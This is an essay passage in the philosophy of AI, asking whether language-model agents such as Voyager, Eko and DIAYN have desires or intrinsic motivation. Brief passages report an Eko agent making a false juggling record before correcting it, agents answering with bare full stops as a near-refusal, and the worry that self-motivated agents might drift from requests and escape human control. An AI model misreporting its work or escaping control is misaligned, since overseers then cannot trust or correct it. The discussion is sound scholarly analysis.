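Butlin replied to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in an article on the agency of language agents. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the debate, he accepts that Smallville's characters are agents and represent their goals. He denies that this is enough for desire, because Radioman's state also combines with his beliefs to produce action without being a desire. Butlin adds two conditions. The agent must use the goal in practical reasoning, which succeeds or fails by whether the chosen actions serve the goal. It must also acquire and change its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, frustration leads people to revise conflicting desires, and their activities strengthen some desires while others fade.

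Voyager arguably meets the condition about reasoning, at least in part, because it makes sticks when it lacks the ones it needs for a shovel. But its overall goal is a piece of text that experience cannot change, so it fails the condition about acquiring and changing goals. Eko does better on that condition because its agents take up projects, revise them after failures and drop them. Agent 10, for example, replaced its false juggling record with a stricter attempt. DIAYN does not clearly meet either condition, although all its skills share a common reward.

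Butlin's conditions may describe human desire too closely. A person with a single obsession that nothing could change would still seem to want something. The conditions are more convincing as a guide to how close an agent comes to having desires. The more its goals respond to each other and to its experience, the less they resemble text that someone else pasted in.

Inconsistency is a separate worry. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents capable of sustaining coherent goals, because these agents inherit the unpredictability of their underlying models. This affects interpretationist accounts most, because they base goals on patterns of behaviour and, as Shea points out in *Representation and Agency*, those patterns need some coherence.

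The evidence that models' preferences are coherent is mixed. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behavior. The two agreed only for certain models, and better in some conditions than in others. In a second experiment, models' answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers varied the test, though they did not change simply at random. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that models' expressions of pleasure and pain reflect an increasingly coherent property, so inconsistency may be a weaker objection to attributing preferences to newer models.

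Eko gives the clearest examples of persistence, such as agent 9's repeated attempts on the Spire. Anyone who assumed that the agent wanted to reach the top could have predicted that it would try another route after each failure. No formula in the software would have helped with that prediction. The dispositional and interpretationist accounts both support attributing a desire to the agent in this case.

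The evidence that these agents want competence itself is weaker. The best example is agent 10's decision to cancel its own juggling record, but ordinary coding habits could also explain that decision. Agent 12 mostly arranged cubes into pictures, which is easier to understand as wanting new pictures than as wanting to become more capable.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, but not if it acted from compulsion or habit. This account works for the shovel, but it can't show that Voyager is attracted to its basic goal, because Voyager doesn't reason its way to that goal. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* also raises the possibility that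 genuine desire requires conscious experience. If so, all four systems could lack genuine desire, however well they reason. They could also lack it on theories that define desire by pleasure.

### What makes a motive intrinsic

In psychology, a motive is intrinsic when someone does an activity for the satisfaction of doing it, such as playing the violin for pleasure, and extrinsic when the activity serves a separate end, such as playing only to pass an exam. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's work made this distinction standard. Many motives are mixed, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep.

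By this standard, most of Voyager's individual tasks are extrinsic. For example, it makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. The chain of reasons ends with the overall goal in the prompt, which includes discovering diverse things and becoming the world's best player.

A designer's reason for building a drive is different from the agent's reason for acting, if it has one. Zhou and colleagues explain that empowerment is appealing because control over the future is useful for almost any final goal, so an agent that seeks control prepares itself for tasks nobody has thought of yet. But an agent trained on empowerment earns its reward whether or not the control turns out to be useful. Similarly, evolution presumably favoured play because it prepares young animals for later life, but a kitten chasing a leaf isn't trying to become a better hunter.

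Psychologists can test for intrinsic motivation by withdrawing an outside reward and watching whether the person carries on. The test is hard to use on machines because persistence alone is little evidence of why an agent acts. If someone switches off DIAYN's reward, the policy stops learning but continues to perform its skills, because it has no way of losing interest. Eko's agents had no reward to withdraw, and they often stopped until an automatic message prompted them to continue.

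Roboticists needed a definition of intrinsic motivation that they could apply to an algorithm. Aubret and colleagues use the one from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, which calls an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing information, whatever the information means. Under this definition, an internal reward is not necessarily intrinsic. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery is low may compute its own reward, but that reward depends on a particular number representing energy. A reward based on prediction error would work the same way if the number represented temperature or colour.

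*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system in which a robot's drives are internal but not intrinsic, because they operate inside the robot but get their purpose from the user. The user tells the robot what to do, for example to stack cylinders from largest to smallest. Language models clarify the request, break it into end states, and write a function for each one. The function's value is zero at the end state and rises as the robot gets further from it, and the robot acts to reduce this value. The drive ends when the job is done, which makes it more like hunger than like the competence motivation that White described.

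DIAYN's basic formula satisfies Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic motivation, but Voyager's curriculum does not, because GPT-4 chooses tasks by what they mean. The definition is useful for sorting algorithms but too strict as an account of human interest, since someone who reads history for pleasure cares what the words mean. Oudeyer and Kaplan could answer that the pleasure lies in the pattern of surprise and understanding, but the same pattern in meaningless symbols would bore most people. In Brändle and colleagues' experiments, players gave up much sooner when the elements had nonsense names and scrambled pictures. They may have stopped partly because they were finding less, but meaning evidently helped keep people playing. Voyager's failure to meet the definition therefore doesn't show that it lacks intrinsic motivation in the psychological sense.

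In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that present language-model agents "are not intrinsically motivated and work only on external inputs", in any sense that matters for creativity. On their account, creative people are interested in the task itself and often find their own problems. They add that intrinsically motivated action should be voluntary and that the person should experience it as their own, so they connect the agents' missing motivation with a lack of consciousness. They call the version of intrinsic motivation used in reinforcement learning "approximate, synthetic", because designers merely give the agent an incentive to find solutions that have desirable features as well as a high score on the task.

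That last description fits systems that add a curiosity bonus to a task reward, but not DIAYN, which trains without any task reward. The claim about external inputs is also less decisive than it sounds, because people respond to their surroundings too. The issue is how much the input determines what an agent does. The agents received an automatic message from Eko to do whatever they wanted, and they found their own problems, such as how to get onto the Spire.

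Franceschelli and Musolesi make a stronger point when they observe that an agent of this kind can't refuse to respond. Some of Eko's agents repeatedly answered messages with a single full stop, which is about as close to refusing as the software allowed. Eko's agents are reasonable candidates for intrinsic motivation if it requires only choosing activities that serve no further end, but none of the systems clearly has it if it requires being free to stop. The further claim about consciousness concerns what creativity requires, and experiments on behaviour can't settle it.

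Franceschelli and Musolesi are not sure that anyone should want agents that enjoy their own tasks. Such an agent might choose useless tasks, or might drift away from what people asked for and escape their control.

### Did the language model change the drive?

One answer is that it makes little difference whether a designer uses mathematics or English to specify what an agent pursues, because the agent still pursues what it was built to pursue. A designer chose DIAYN's formula and its discriminator's inputs, and a designer also wrote Voyager's prompt. This argument is strongest against the idea that a language model frees an agent from its designers. For example, a few lines of Voyager's prompt directly limit what the agent tries by ruling out building and planting.

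But the designers specified much less of Voyager's behaviour. The prompt lets GPT-4 choose the tasks, and GPT-4 learned about Minecraft from text by people who had never heard of the project. Two drives can also differ even when the same source specified both, as hunger and curiosity do although evolution produced them both.

A more promising answer is that the drive has gained content. On most theories, a desire is for some state of affairs. If Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether she would be satisfied by owning a cup or only by drinking it, and about how soon she wants it. "Craft 1 stone shovel" has such satisfaction conditions before the agent does anything, whereas DIAYN's code 3 has none until training happens to attach a behaviour to it. An agent that can describe an achievement can look for another route to it, ask what it requires and recognise when it has failed. This difference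 also explains why renaming every object would disrupt a language model's curriculum but leave DIAYN's objective unchanged.

The tasks have specific content, but they change every few minutes, and it is not obvious that whatever keeps choosing them has that content too. Radioman's state is perfectly specific and still seems not to be a desire, so specific content may not be enough. DIAYN's drive also has some content, since its aim can be described in a few words. The language model has clearly made the goals richer, but whether it has made the drive richer depends on whether the goals belong together. There is a reasonable case that Voyager's do, since one tool leads to the next. The case for OMNI is weaker, because its model only removes tasks that resemble earlier ones.

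Others would say that the model has no drive and is only following an instruction. An employee told to "go and learn something new" may spend the afternoon learning without any interest in it. In *TerraLingua*, changing the end of the prompt was enough to make agents create artifacts at the expense of finding food. If a few sentences can create or remove a passion for making things, it is natural to attribute the behavior to those sentences rather than to a drive.

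Under the definition used here, an instruction that keeps a system choosing new activities is part of its drive, so these agents have a drive, though they may not have desires. An instruction to explore leaves almost everything open, so something else must determine what the agents do. In Eko's case, changing the model altered the agents' activities far more than removing the description of a curious character did. The instructions therefore don't explain what the agents chose, though the automatic messages explain much of why they kept going.

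Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a test for a more extreme version of this objection, in which the agent is only a puppet. According to Sorbonne Université, they hold that a thing lacks a mind of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails this test because the puppeteer intends each movement. Voyager passes because nobody had any view about whether it should make a shovel at a particular moment. This removes one reason to deny that Voyager has desires, but it doesn't show that Voyager has them, since a falling leaf also passes.

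The remaining answer is that the drive is real but comes from people rather than from the agent. OMNI's model predicts what people would find interesting, which it could do without having any interests of its own. In the synonym test in Crafter, GPT-3 dismissed phrases that the agent still had to learn, and a drive that belonged to the agent should have responded to that need. Voyager and Eko are harder to describe this way, because nobody asked their models to predict other people's tastes. Still, their ideas of what to do come largely from human writing.

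### Interests learned from other people

People also learn from others what is worth doing. A child born in another century would not have wanted to master chess openings or skateboarding tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win and wants this for its own sake. He wasn't born with that desire, but people still consider it his own. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores social learning as one source of what people find rewarding. If coming from human culture disqualified a motive, most adult motives would be disqualified.

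What happens to the interest afterwards seems to matter more. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot, and asks what would be enough to make her autonomous. Part of his answer is that she can reflect on her desires, identifying with some and rejecting others. He doesn't claim this is necessary, but it is one way a borrowed interest could become someone's own, regardless of its origin.

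A child who takes up chess because her brother plays it may discover that she hates sitting still. Whether she quits or continues for his sake, her own experience has changed her interest in chess. Voyager can fail at a task and return to it later, but a disappointing experience with diamonds could not lead it to question whether they are worth having. OMNI shifts practice away from tasks on which the agent makes no progress, but this does not change the language model's assessment of those tasks. Eko could write in its notes that it was tired of pictures, and a later session could act on the note. This would be a limited form of reflection on its own history.

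Babies grasp, drop and throw things long before anyone can tell them what is interesting, so culture adds to motives they already have. A language model, by contrast, got its sense of what is interesting from text, and it may have no earlier motives to check that sense against. This is a good reason to doubt that the model's interests began as its own. It is a weaker reason to think they can never become its own, because feedback from the environment can supply some of what is missing, as it did when Minecraft rejected impossible recipes.

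An experiment could distinguish an interest changed by experience from one that repeats human writing. Researchers could put copies of one agent in two similar worlds. In one, diamonds would make many new things possible and clay would be useless, while in the other the roles would be reversed. After a long period without tasks, each agent would enter a new world where both materials were equally useful and equally easy to get. If an agent from the clay world still sought diamonds, it would be following what people had written, whereas seeking clay would show that its own experience had outweighed that writing. Telling the agent beforehand that both materials were equally useful would help to show whether it had come to like clay or expected clay to be useful again.

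Eko already provides a rough version of this, because thirteen copies of the same model on identical islands developed different habits. One juggled and another made pictures, so the text they were all trained on can't explain the difference. But some of the difference came from chance and mistakes. Agent 12 kept making pictures partly because it wrongly concluded that it couldn't climb. People's interests sometimes develop the same way, as when someone takes up painting after deciding, on poor evidence, that they are bad at mathematics.
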